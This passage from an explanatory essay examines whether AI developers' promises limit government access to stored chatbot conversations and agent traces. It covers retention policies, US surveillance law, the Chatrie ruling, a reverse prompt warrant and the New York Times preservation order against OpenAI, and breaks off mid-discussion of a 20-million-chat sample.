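# Can AI developers credibly promise limits on government access to user conversations?

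## What AI developers promise and what they store

AI developers run most chatbots and agents on servers they own or rent. A question to ChatGPT therefore leaves the user's device, and the developer usually keeps a copy of the question and the answer. Police, intelligence services and other agencies can ask for that copy. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) have all published terms on when they will hand it over, and a user can easily read those terms as a promise that governments will not otherwise get access. The protection such a promise offers depends first on what the company stores, because it cannot hand over records it does not have.

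Companies divide the data they store into content data, which is what the user typed or uploaded and what the model returned, and non-content data, such as the user's name, email address, payment details and login times. Anthropic uses this division when it counts government requests. The division matters because US authorities generally need stronger legal process (a formal demand backed by law, such as a subpoena, court order or search warrant) to get content than to get account details.

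### From the device into storage

Suppose a Mac user takes a screenshot of a letter from the tax office and asks ChatGPT what it means. The app uploads the image, and the upload can start before the user sends the message, according to OpenAI's help page *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects the IP address, the browser or device type, the time and the device's general location. It may already have the user's name, date of birth and payment information. One question therefore leaves behind the letter, the answer, and enough non-content data to work out who asked, when and roughly where.

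Companies differ in how long they keep this data, mostly in the exceptions they make. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). For xAI, it relies on a clause from the privacy policy of May 5, 2026, as copied by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

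| Developer | An ordinary consumer chat | What stays longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Files saved separately from the chat, until the user deletes those too; anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal obligations |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Chats that automated systems flag as breaking the usage policy, up to 2 years, and the safety scores for them, up to 7; feedback, 5 years; de-identified training copies, up to 5 years, if the user allows training |
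| Google | 18 months, unless the user deletes it sooner or picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit; 72 hours with the "Keep Activity" setting off | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |
| xAI | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it | Anything necessary for "legal, compliance, or safety purposes" |

OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, while Google keeps the Gemini equivalent for 72 hours. Because of these defaults, an investigator who learns of a suspect a week after the conversation would probably find a copy at OpenAI but not at Google.

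The right-hand column deserves more attention than the 30-day figure. Anthropic keeps chats flagged by its safety filters for two years, and these are presumably more likely than most to interest the police. Google's three-year copies are less useful for finding a person because Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, though the text can still identify the author.

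Business customers get different terms. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes data that passes through its API, the interface other companies use to build on Claude, within 30 days, with exceptions for law and policy enforcement. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store prompts and responses after answering. But since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for its most capable class of models, even for customers with zero data retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026).

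### What an agent adds

The same user could also give the whole tax problem to an agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. The agent might search last year's correspondence with an accountant, open a spouse's payslip, log in to the tax office's website and fill in a form. The stored record of this work, called an agent trace, can contain every file, web page, message and tool result the agent handled.

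OpenAI normally erases deleted conversations within 30 days, but according to its *ChatGPT agent* help page, it may keep deleted agent chats and their screenshots for up to 90 days.

Google gives the fullest account of what a trace holds. Its Gemini Spark agent uses a remote browser and a remote computer. Google processes page content from the browser and cookies "that contain your website authentication info". The agent saves code and working files on the remote computer, and these may include sensitive material from connected apps. Google's notice also covers the model's "thinking steps". The cookies seem to me different from the rest because a live login cookie can often open the account it came from, so a trace may give access to further data as well as record past work.

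Spark also limits some of the choices Gemini users have elsewhere. It works only with Keep Activity on, so nobody can use it under the 72-hour rule. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't delete the remote browser and computer data, which users have to clear separately.

Much of a trace is information about other people, such as an accountant or a spouse, who never agreed to the developer's terms. Google acknowledges that it processes "personal data about others" when, for instance, a user asks it to summarize an email from a named contact. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, which ConductAtlas has compared with the earlier version, data Claude retrieves from a connected service "becomes part of your Inputs", and the user is responsible for having the right to share it. Disconnecting the service afterwards doesn't necessarily remove the data. OpenAI explains in *How to delete and archive chats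 in ChatGPT* that a conversation that used data from a connected app keeps that data until the user deletes the conversation.

Developers promise to notify the user when a government asks for data, but none promises to notify the accountant, whose letters may be what the government wants.

A trace is also harder than a chat to divide into content and non-content. The text of an email is plainly content, but a list of visited web addresses or a login cookie fits less easily into either class. The legal process that the company promises to require depends on the class.

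These promises assume that the tool collects only what its maker describes. In July 2026 a security researcher found that xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was copying entire code repositories to a storage bucket the company controlled. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that in one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk promised that the company would delete everything, but Axios noted that it remained unclear how customers could check. For anyone relying on a retention policy, this is worse than a long retention period, because customers may not have known there was anything to delete.

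### Who else holds a copy

Developers are rarely the only ones holding users' data. OpenAI passes personal data to vendors for services such as hosting, cloud services and customer support. At least under its European addendum (xAI, 2025), xAI shares parts of users' input with Brave, a search company, to include search results in its answers.

An employer may see more of an employee's AI conversations than any vendor does. Administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise or business account can access its users' content. Google lets administrators of Workspace, its office suite, decide how long to keep their organization's Gemini conversations, including indefinitely. Employees don't set this period, so those who assume that the company's default applies, or that chats last until they delete them, may be wrong.

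If the tax question had gone to a budgeting app built on Claude, the app's maker could keep the conversation under its own policy, while Anthropic kept the API copy. When a customer uses Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained prompts and outputs stay with Amazon or Google.

Each of these holders can receive a government demand, and a promise binds only the company that made it. When a government seeks data on an API or enterprise customer, Anthropic's procedure is generally to ask it to approach the customer first. This gives the customer a chance to object, but it helps the customer's employees and users only if the customer has promised them something too.

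### Procedure, retention and inability

Developers make three kinds of promises. Promises about procedure set conditions for handing over data, for example that the company will act only under valid legal process, will notify the user and will challenge demands that are too broad. Promises about use and retention limit how the company uses chats and how long it keeps them, for example by ruling out training on them or setting a deadline for deletion. In a promise of inability, the company says it has no data to hand over, or none it can read.

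These promises require different amounts of trust. Under a procedural promise, the company still stores the data, so users' protection depends on how it responds when a demand arrives. Retention limits reduce the amount of stored data, provided the company does delete it and no court orders it to stop. If the company promises that it is unable to hand over conversations, its later behavior matters much less, but users must trust that the system works as described.

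Companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet traffic, have tested this last sort of promise in court. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* recounts that Yegor Sak, head of the VPN company Windscribe, had to appear before a Greek court in April 2025 after a Windscribe user allegedly committed a crime. Windscribe kept no logs, so it had no data on the user to hand over, and the court threw the case out. A chatbot developer that stores conversations can't say it has no data to hand over, however firm its procedures are.

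Some promises sound as if the developer is unable to read conversations, when they only limit how it uses them. For data it retains from its most capable models, Anthropic states that by default "no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations". It then says that a small set of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, for example after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. These limits help protect conversations from a curious employee, but they don't put the text out of a government's reach, because the company can still access it. Anthropic also keeps data past 30 days when the law requires it.

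### The current wording

OpenAI sets out the clearest procedural limits. Under its policy on government requests, in force since January 1, 2026, it asks US authorities for a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before disclosing non-content data, and it releases content only "in response to a valid warrant or equivalent" (OpenAI, 2026). It also "provides notice to the user before disclosing the information", except when the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. This promise of notice is firmer than in the 2024 version, where OpenAI said only that it "may give prior notice".

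Anthropic sets one standard for all user data: "valid legal process (eg., a validly issued subpoena or warrant)". Read literally, this standard could let the government obtain a conversation with only a subpoena. Anthropic probably doesn't mean that, since its report on government requests gives a search warrant as its example of a US demand for content, but an example in a report is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic reserves the right to reject requests that are "overly broad or vague", and it promises to notify users except where it believes the law prohibits it or in rare cases such as risk to a child.

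xAI now receives government requests under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. SpaceXSI will release non-public user information only "as required by appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The company doesn't separate content from non-content in these guidelines, and it makes no promise there to notify the user. It does decline to process overly broad or vague requests.

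Google says US authorities need "at least" a subpoena to get basic subscriber information and, in criminal cases, a court order for other non-content records and a search warrant for content. These requirements resemble OpenAI's rule, but Google presents them as a description of US law. Google adds its own commitment in its *Requests for User Information FAQs*, saying that it tries to narrow requests for too much information and sometimes objects to producing any.

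OpenAI's promise to require "a valid warrant" and xAI's promise to require "appropriate legal process" are much the same if the law already requires a warrant for a chatbot conversation. If a court decides that the law requires less, xAI could comply without breaking its promise, but OpenAI would have to fight the demand or explain why something short of a warrant is "equivalent".

Exceptions weaken all these promises, though the terms for emergencies are fairly strict. OpenAI requires a good-faith belief that there is a "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the data is necessary to prevent it. Anthropic's exception covers "imminent physical harm or death" that quick disclosure may avert.

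The general privacy policies go further. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with government authorities, in compliance with the law, if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms, its policies or the law. It may also share data to protect the safety of its users or the public. Anthropic's July 2026 text permits disclosure on a "good-faith belief" that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", or to enforce Anthropic's terms. The harm need not be imminent. A version dated September 10, 2026 has since replaced that text; ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* page records a new date and a restructured Korean section. The part of xAI's policy that ConductAtlas quotes allows disclosure in response to "lawful requests" as well as legal process, and to protect "the rights and property of xAI" and others. Google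 has used similar good-faith language, for instance in the YouTube Kids notice that ConductAtlas excerpts.

These clauses don't strictly contradict the warrant promise. OpenAI's policy on government requests governs what the company does "in response to a government request", while its privacy policy also covers what the company may disclose voluntarily. That includes a police referral, in which a developer reports a user to the police on its own initiative. A conversation can therefore reach the police without a warrant, though a user who has read only the policy on government requests could reasonably believe otherwise.

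### Four tests of a promise

A promise to limit government access is credible to the extent that the developer is legally free to keep it and has a reason to, and that outsiders can see whether the developer keeps it and can penalize a breach. OpenAI's statement that it releases content to law enforcement only on a valid warrant or equivalent is a good test case because it is among the most specific from the four companies.

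OpenAI's promise matters most when an agency requests a conversation that the law allows OpenAI to hand over but doesn't require it to. OpenAI can refuse such requests and has said it will. The promise adds little where the law already requires a warrant. Where the law compels disclosure on less than a warrant, OpenAI can object in court but must comply if it loses.

A developer also has a decent incentive to refuse informal requests. People tell chatbots about medical, legal and family troubles, and a company known for handing over conversations informally would presumably lose some of those users, along with business customers who worry about their own secrets. The incentive could weaken if the agency asking also regulates the company or buys from it.

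Outsiders can see only part of how AI developers handle government requests. For July to December 2025, OpenAI reported 75 requests for content and disclosures in 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests, nearly double. OpenAI seems not to hand over content every time it is asked, but readers can't tell from these numbers whether a valid warrant lay behind each of the 62 disclosures. The affected users might be able to check, if OpenAI was allowed to tell them.

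OpenAI's promise is weakest on the consequences of breaking it. OpenAI specifies no penalty or compensation for a breach, and it describes the document containing the promise as "solely intended for use by law enforcement" or government representatives. A user who discovered a breach would first have to argue that OpenAI had made the promise to users at all.

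## Subpoenas and search warrants in the United States

The Stored Communications Act and the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution mostly determine whether US police need a warrant to get a conversation from a chatbot developer, whatever the developer has promised. The Act, passed in 1986, governs when online providers may or must disclose users' data. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a warrant. Lawyers are still working out how both apply to chatbots.

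### The ladder of demands

Under the Act's rules on compelled disclosure, in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, an investigator seeking more revealing data generally has to make a stronger case to a more independent reviewer.

| Demand | Who issues it | What the government must show | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | The agency itself | Nothing | No data, but the provider must keep what it has for 90 days, with a 90-day extension on request |
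| Subpoena | An agency with statutory power to issue one, or a prosecutor for a grand jury or trial | The Act sets no standard; other law generally requires only relevance | Name, address, login times, network address, length and type of service, means of payment |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge | "Specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The same, plus other non-content data |
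| Search warrant | A judge or magistrate | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | The same, plus content data |

If police subpoenaed OpenAI about the user with the tax letter, they could get the user's name, payment card details and login times. They would normally need a warrant to read the letter.

But the Act requires a warrant only for messages that have been in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content that a "remote computing service" holds for a customer, an agency can use a subpoena or a 2703(d) order instead. It has to notify the customer first, though it can sometimes delay the notice. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, call this scheme "the mullet of surveillance law". Both are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado later ran Google's law enforcement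 team for 13 years, so they are unlikely to oppose police access by reflex. McCutcheon (2024) argues that the subpoena provision is unconstitutional.

Many stored chatbot conversations would fall within this exception. Under Google's 18-month default, for instance, someone who uses Gemini at a steady rate will have about two thirds of their stored chats older than 180 days.

### Why email needs a warrant anyway

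When Congress passed the Act, the Constitution gave little protection to records people had left with a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court had held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips, because the customer had voluntarily given them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the phone numbers a person dials. Applied literally to chatbots, this third-party doctrine would leave every prompt without constitutional protection, since the user sends each one to a company.

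A federal appeals court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his provider without a warrant. The court held that people can reasonably expect their emails to stay private even though a provider stores them, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional where it let the government get them without a warrant. The court still let prosecutors use Warshak's emails because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but large providers began demanding warrants for content across the country. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* describes OpenAI's warrant rule as now standard for tech companies.

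### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court followed in 2018 with *Carpenter v. United States*, which required a warrant for a week or more of records showing which cell towers a phone had used. Its next big step was *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police had no suspect in the $195,000 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to find the phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous location records for 19 users, then records covering a longer period for nine of those, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

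The justices held, by six votes to three, that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they got Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only two hours and was held by Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, compared the data to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users reasonably view as their own even on Google's servers. The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching the feature on. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that they don't lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

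The same reasoning extends easily to chatbots. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that courts are more likely to protect data the more users treat it as their own or the more it reveals about their personal activities. Both factors favor protecting chatbot conversations. For example, a conversation about a tax letter contains a private document, and the user can reread, continue or delete the conversation.

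The holding covers only location data, though. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a person's Google search history still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine", and many people now use chatbots as search engines. Alito also stressed that Google used Chatrie's data for its own business, including advertising, rather than just storing it for him. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a developer that trains its models on users' chats.

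Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but treated the location data as Chatrie's property. He noted that Google's terms called the data "your" information, let Chatrie edit, export and delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorized disclosure. Under this approach, a developer's privacy terms could help determine whether the Constitution protects a chat. Only Gorsuch took this approach in *Chatrie*, but it gives developers a reason to write terms that leave users in control of their chats.

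After *Chatrie*, a court will probably require a warrant for the text of a conversation. How much that would help the user is less clear. The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, and whether prosecutors could use the evidence anyway because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says this good-faith exception will "almost certainly" apply. If it does, Chatrie, like Warshak, will have won on the privacy question but failed to keep the evidence out of court.

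*Chatrie* also restricts the police, not the companies, as ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out. A developer that voluntarily gives the government a conversation doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment, because the amendment limits only the government and those acting for it.

### Are prompts and responses "contents"?

The Stored Communications Act bars the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of users' communications, with exceptions such as emergencies. If the Act doesn't cover AI developers, that ban won't stop them from handing chats over voluntarily, even if the Fourth Amendment protects those chats from the police.

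The Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of business. An electronic communication service gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications", as an email provider does. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services". A chatbot developer easily fits the second description, because its computers process the text users send, and it arguably fits the first as well.

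It is harder to say whether typing to a machine is communication at all. Salgado and Pell, quoted by Pfefferkorn, argue that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated traffic between browsers and websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although no human is at the other end. Courts have also counted search queries and text entered in web forms as contents. The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which Pfefferkorn reads as covering both the user's prompts and the model's answers.

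The government has acted as if this were right. When Homeland Security Investigations sought a warrant directed at OpenAI in Maine in 2025, its agent cited the Act's provisions on contents. Pfefferkorn treats this as something like a concession but warns that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template for email warrants. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI alongside Google and Verizon as subject to the wider 1986 law that contains the Act.

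Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 panel of lawyers who thought that the Act covered many chatbots and that chats could reasonably count as contents. They also acknowledged that the Act's "technical and outdated definitions" could persuade a court otherwise.

The statute's wording may leave some chat histories unprotected. The warrant rule for electronic communication services applies to messages in "electronic storage", which the law defines as backups and temporary copies made in transit. A chat history that the user keeps and returns to may be neither. The rule for remote computing services applies only if the provider holds the material "solely" to provide storage or processing, and isn't authorized to access it for the purposes of any other service. A developer that trains new models on chats arguably uses them for something else, so a prosecutor could argue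 that a user who allows training loses the statute's protection. The developer could answer that improving the model is part of the processing service, and a court may well prefer that to a reading that would strip protection from so many people.

Congress could settle the matter. Pell and Salgado propose a single rule requiring a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to disclose content, whatever its age. A bipartisan Senate bill from June 1, 2026, would update the Act's privacy protections. PolicySoup's *S. 4649 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

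Developers might have mixed feelings about a clear answer. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the same two definitions help determine which companies the government can reach under foreign intelligence law, so a developer that wants the Act's protections for its users may also be accepting obligations under that law.

### Data an agent fetched from somewhere else

The Act's provision on remote computing covers communications that the provider received from a customer, and material "created by means of computer processing" of those communications. This wording fits a chatbot's answers well, because the model creates them by processing the customer's prompt.

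An agent trace is a harder case, because much of it comes from elsewhere. When an agent opens a payslip in Google Drive, the file travels from Google to OpenAI. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI didn't receive it "from" the customer, so this part of the Act doesn't apply. The customer's lawyer would reply that the agent fetched the file on the customer's instructions and through the customer's account, so the Act should treat it as if the customer had downloaded the payslip and uploaded it by hand. The lawyer's argument seems better, since it would be odd for protection to depend on whether the customer or the agent transferred the file, but it is untested. If it failed, the same payslip would have weaker statutory protection at OpenAI than at Google, and investigators would have a reason to approach OpenAI first.

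*Chatrie* supports the customer's claim to privacy here, because Kagan listed documents and emails on a company's servers among private materials. But a panel described by Perkins Coie warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when a user relies on layers of AI agents or outside plug-ins, because so many companies may then have access to the data.

The police will also need different kinds of legal process for different parts of a trace. The text of web pages, screenshots and the model's reasoning are probably contents, as are web addresses that include search terms. Timestamps and the names of connected services look more like non-content records, which the police can get with a 2703(d) order. ZwillGen thinks such orders may no longer be enough for some especially sensitive records after *Chatrie*. A warrant for OpenAI's records presumably wouldn't let the police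 use a login cookie to enter the customer's Google account, because a warrant has to specify what they may search.

The accountant whose letters are in the trace has the weakest position. Under a 1978 precedent that Alito cites in *Chatrie*, people can't rely on someone else's Fourth Amendment rights to exclude evidence. An accountant facing charges would have to show a personal expectation of privacy in OpenAI's records of a client's account, which would be hard.

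### The Maine warrant

The best-known US demand for chatbot data came from a child abuse investigation. Since 2019, Homeland Security Investigations had been trying to identify a suspected operator of at least 15 forums on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Heise's *Precedent* reports that the forums had at least 300,000 users. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator of one forum mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. One prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, and another had produced verses in the style of Donald Trump about loving the song "Y.M.C.A."

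The agents now had text from an account but not the user's name. They obtained a warrant that described the two prompts and the responses, and required OpenAI to provide the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Forbes revealed the warrant in October 2025. In an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Forbes called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data.

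This was a reverse prompt warrant, which requires a developer to identify the account behind a given prompt or response, but it was a narrow one. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers it properly scoped because the affidavit gave ample reason to connect this user with the forums and the match was very unlikely to bring in anyone else. Two strangers might both ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but a chatbot varies its wording from one run to the next, so a long response is almost unique to one conversation.

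The warrant narrowly specified whose account OpenAI should search, but the agents also wanted the user's other conversations with ChatGPT, which can cover much of a person's life.

The agents did not need OpenAI's data to identify the suspect. According to heise, it was enough that the suspect had told the undercover agent about undergoing medical examinations, living in Germany for seven years and having a father who served in Afghanistan. The case shows that OpenAI can find an account from a piece of text, but it is little evidence that investigators need OpenAI to do so.

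Pfefferkorn reports that the FBI has also obtained a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. The FBI already knew who the suspect was and could name the account, so this was an ordinary warrant. It got the warrant even though xAI's guidelines mention a subpoena as one form of appropriate legal process. The warrant is under seal, so outsiders can't tell whether the FBI thought the law required one.

### When a prompt matches many accounts

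Suppose the police are investigating an arson and ask OpenAI for every account that mentioned the address of the burned house. Pfefferkorn uses a similar example about Google searches, in which the results might include the arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. The agents in Maine had reason to suspect the one person they were looking for, whereas the police here would be searching everyone's conversations to find a suspect.

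Google's experience suggests how quickly such demands could grow. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. They eventually made up over a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google then changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

State courts have split on the closest precedent, reverse warrants for search terms. Colorado's Supreme Court has treated Google searches as private. Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected search records, as Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, explains. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which litigated *Chatrie*, urges defense lawyers to challenge such rulings now. The association's *Chatrie v. United States* argues that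 prompts are "not materially different" from search queries and deserve the same protection. That comparison helps chatbot users in Colorado but could hurt them in Pennsylvania, where they might do better to argue that a long conversation reveals more than a search does.

Investigators also have serious arguments for access. When a crime has no known suspect, a reverse search may be the only lead. The police in *Chatrie* had interviewed witnesses and watched surveillance footage without identifying the robber, and the forum administrator in Maine had stayed anonymous for years. Chats can also show what a person was thinking, which is often the hardest thing to prove. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 US cases in two years that involved chatbot histories, and that experts said such records reveal thought and intent with unusual clarity.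 Investigators can also fairly point out that a judge has approved any search made under a warrant.

Reading chats is intrusive for the same reason it is useful, and a reverse search includes the conversations of people nobody suspects. Pfefferkorn worries about warrants for prompts on protests, abortion or immigration status. Judges don't always keep such searches narrow. In *Chatrie*, the police initially asked for further data on all 19 users, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that they narrowed the list "only because Google insisted on it".

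A judge could reasonably allow a search for a long, unusual passage that probably came from one account, and refuse one for a common phrase or a street address. *Chatrie* gives lower courts no rule for cases in between, such as a rare question about a particular poison, where the police might expect five matches and have good reason to suspect one of the five.

Much will therefore depend on how developers respond to such warrants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants them to commit to resisting bulk demands, which it says often fail the constitutional test for a valid warrant. OpenAI already says that a request must contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The Maine warrant arguably met this condition without naming an account. A warrant for everyone who mentioned a street address seems to fail it, although the plural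 "account(s)" could allow OpenAI to comply. To resist a warrant signed by a judge, OpenAI would have to persuade the court that the warrant is invalid, because the company's own policy isn't a legal defense.

### Which promises the law supports

The promise to demand a warrant for content has the most legal support. If an agency subpoenaed a year-old conversation from OpenAI, the agency could cite the 180-day exception. OpenAI could respond with *Warshak* and *Chatrie*, and would probably win. The promise still matters because someone has to object, and the Act would generally protect a company from lawsuits for following a subpoena's terms without objecting. That immunity doesn't depend on what the company promised its users, so OpenAI might well have it even if it broke its promise.

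Promises about account details are weaker. A developer can insist on a subpoena, but an agency with the power to issue one doesn't need a judge's approval. The developer then has to disclose the user's name, network address and payment details. For a pseudonymous user, this disclosure may matter most.

Whether users are notified depends largely on the developer, because the government doesn't have to tell them when it gets a warrant for content or any kind of legal process for account records. Unless the law forbids it, OpenAI can tell users about a request and so give them a chance to object, which the Act does not. If a court has prohibited notice, OpenAI says it will notify the user once the order expires, but by then the government will usually have the data.

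The law only partly supports promises to fight broad demands. A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow a 2703(d) order if the request is unusually large or unduly burdensome. These grounds protect the provider's time more than the user's privacy, and searching a database for a phrase may not be much of a burden. For warrants, section 2703 spells out a right to challenge only in some cases involving foreigners' data and a conflict with foreign law. Providers can raise other objections, but Pell and Salgado evidently think the providers' position needs strengthening, since they propose a clearer role for providers in objecting. They would also let courts exclude evidence obtained in breach of specified parts of the Act, a remedy the Act currently lacks.

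Deletion promises are the easiest for the police to override. Under the Act, a provider must preserve the records it has when a government agency asks, even without a judge's approval. Suppose a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation on March 1. OpenAI would normally erase it by March 31. If the police send a preservation request on March 20, OpenAI must keep the conversation until June 18, or until mid-September if they renew the request. OpenAI says it will honor valid preservation requests and "may" tell the user about them. The police still need a warrant to read the conversation, but with a renewal they have about six months to get one.

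## Court orders that override deletion promises

A police preservation request usually concerns particular accounts, but in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep the deleted conversations of most ChatGPT users. Newspapers had requested the order in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 and other publishers later joined. This kind of order, called a preservation order, requires a party to keep data it would otherwise delete so that the other side can use it as evidence.

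### The order to keep deleted chats

The publishers wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they complained that OpenAI was deleting many of the answers that could prove it. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, addressed the complaint at a hearing in January 2025. In *Order*, Wang (2025) recounts asking OpenAI whether there was a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not" keep the deleted chats. She also described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times' paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

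OpenAI had not answered her question by May 13, when she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order had no end date. It covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, says the order also covered data that people had a statutory right to have erased.

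OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider the order. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little, and that the publishers were only speculating about what the deleted ones contained. Wang refused on May 16, though she acknowledged that OpenAI might have "contractual obligations" to its users. By then, OpenAI had told her it was taking steps to comply, which answered her question about whether it could.

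The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI could therefore have kept chats that people deleted in another company's app built on its models, whatever the app's maker had promised. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or API customers with zero data retention, from whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

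Two users tried to join the case to oppose the order, and both failed. *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Wang rejected the first user's request because he had filed it on behalf of his company without a lawyer. That left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy. Its interests overlapped with theirs, but it also stood to gain if the publishers had less evidence.

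OpenAI then took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected them on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. OpenAI had also argued that the order undermined the privacy its terms led users to expect. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Stein suggested those same terms allowed OpenAI to retain data as part of a legal process.

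OpenAI's deletion promise contains an exception for data the company has to keep "for legal or security reasons". This wording lets OpenAI obey a court order without breaking its promise, but it also left the company with fewer arguments to make on its users' behalf.

The publishers and OpenAI negotiated an agreement, approved by Wang on October 9, 2025, that ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26, after about four and a half months. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts that both sides had agreed on. If a user in Germany and a user in Ohio had both deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI could now erase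 the German user's chat, months late, but had to keep the Ohio user's.

OpenAI said the remaining data came from April to September 2025. The April start presumably reflects the 30-day rule, since chats users deleted in mid-April were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. OpenAI said a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, but gave no date for erasing it.

### Twenty million conversations

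The publishers also asked to read a random sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample therefore did not come from the deleted chats OpenAI had set aside in 2025.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) puts the original request at 120 million and reports that OpenAI offered 20 million. The two sides then disputed whether the publishers should get all 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search them and hand over only conversations that might contain Times text, arguing that 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The Times' lawyers pointed out that another AI company had agreed to hand over 5 million chats in a different lawsuit.

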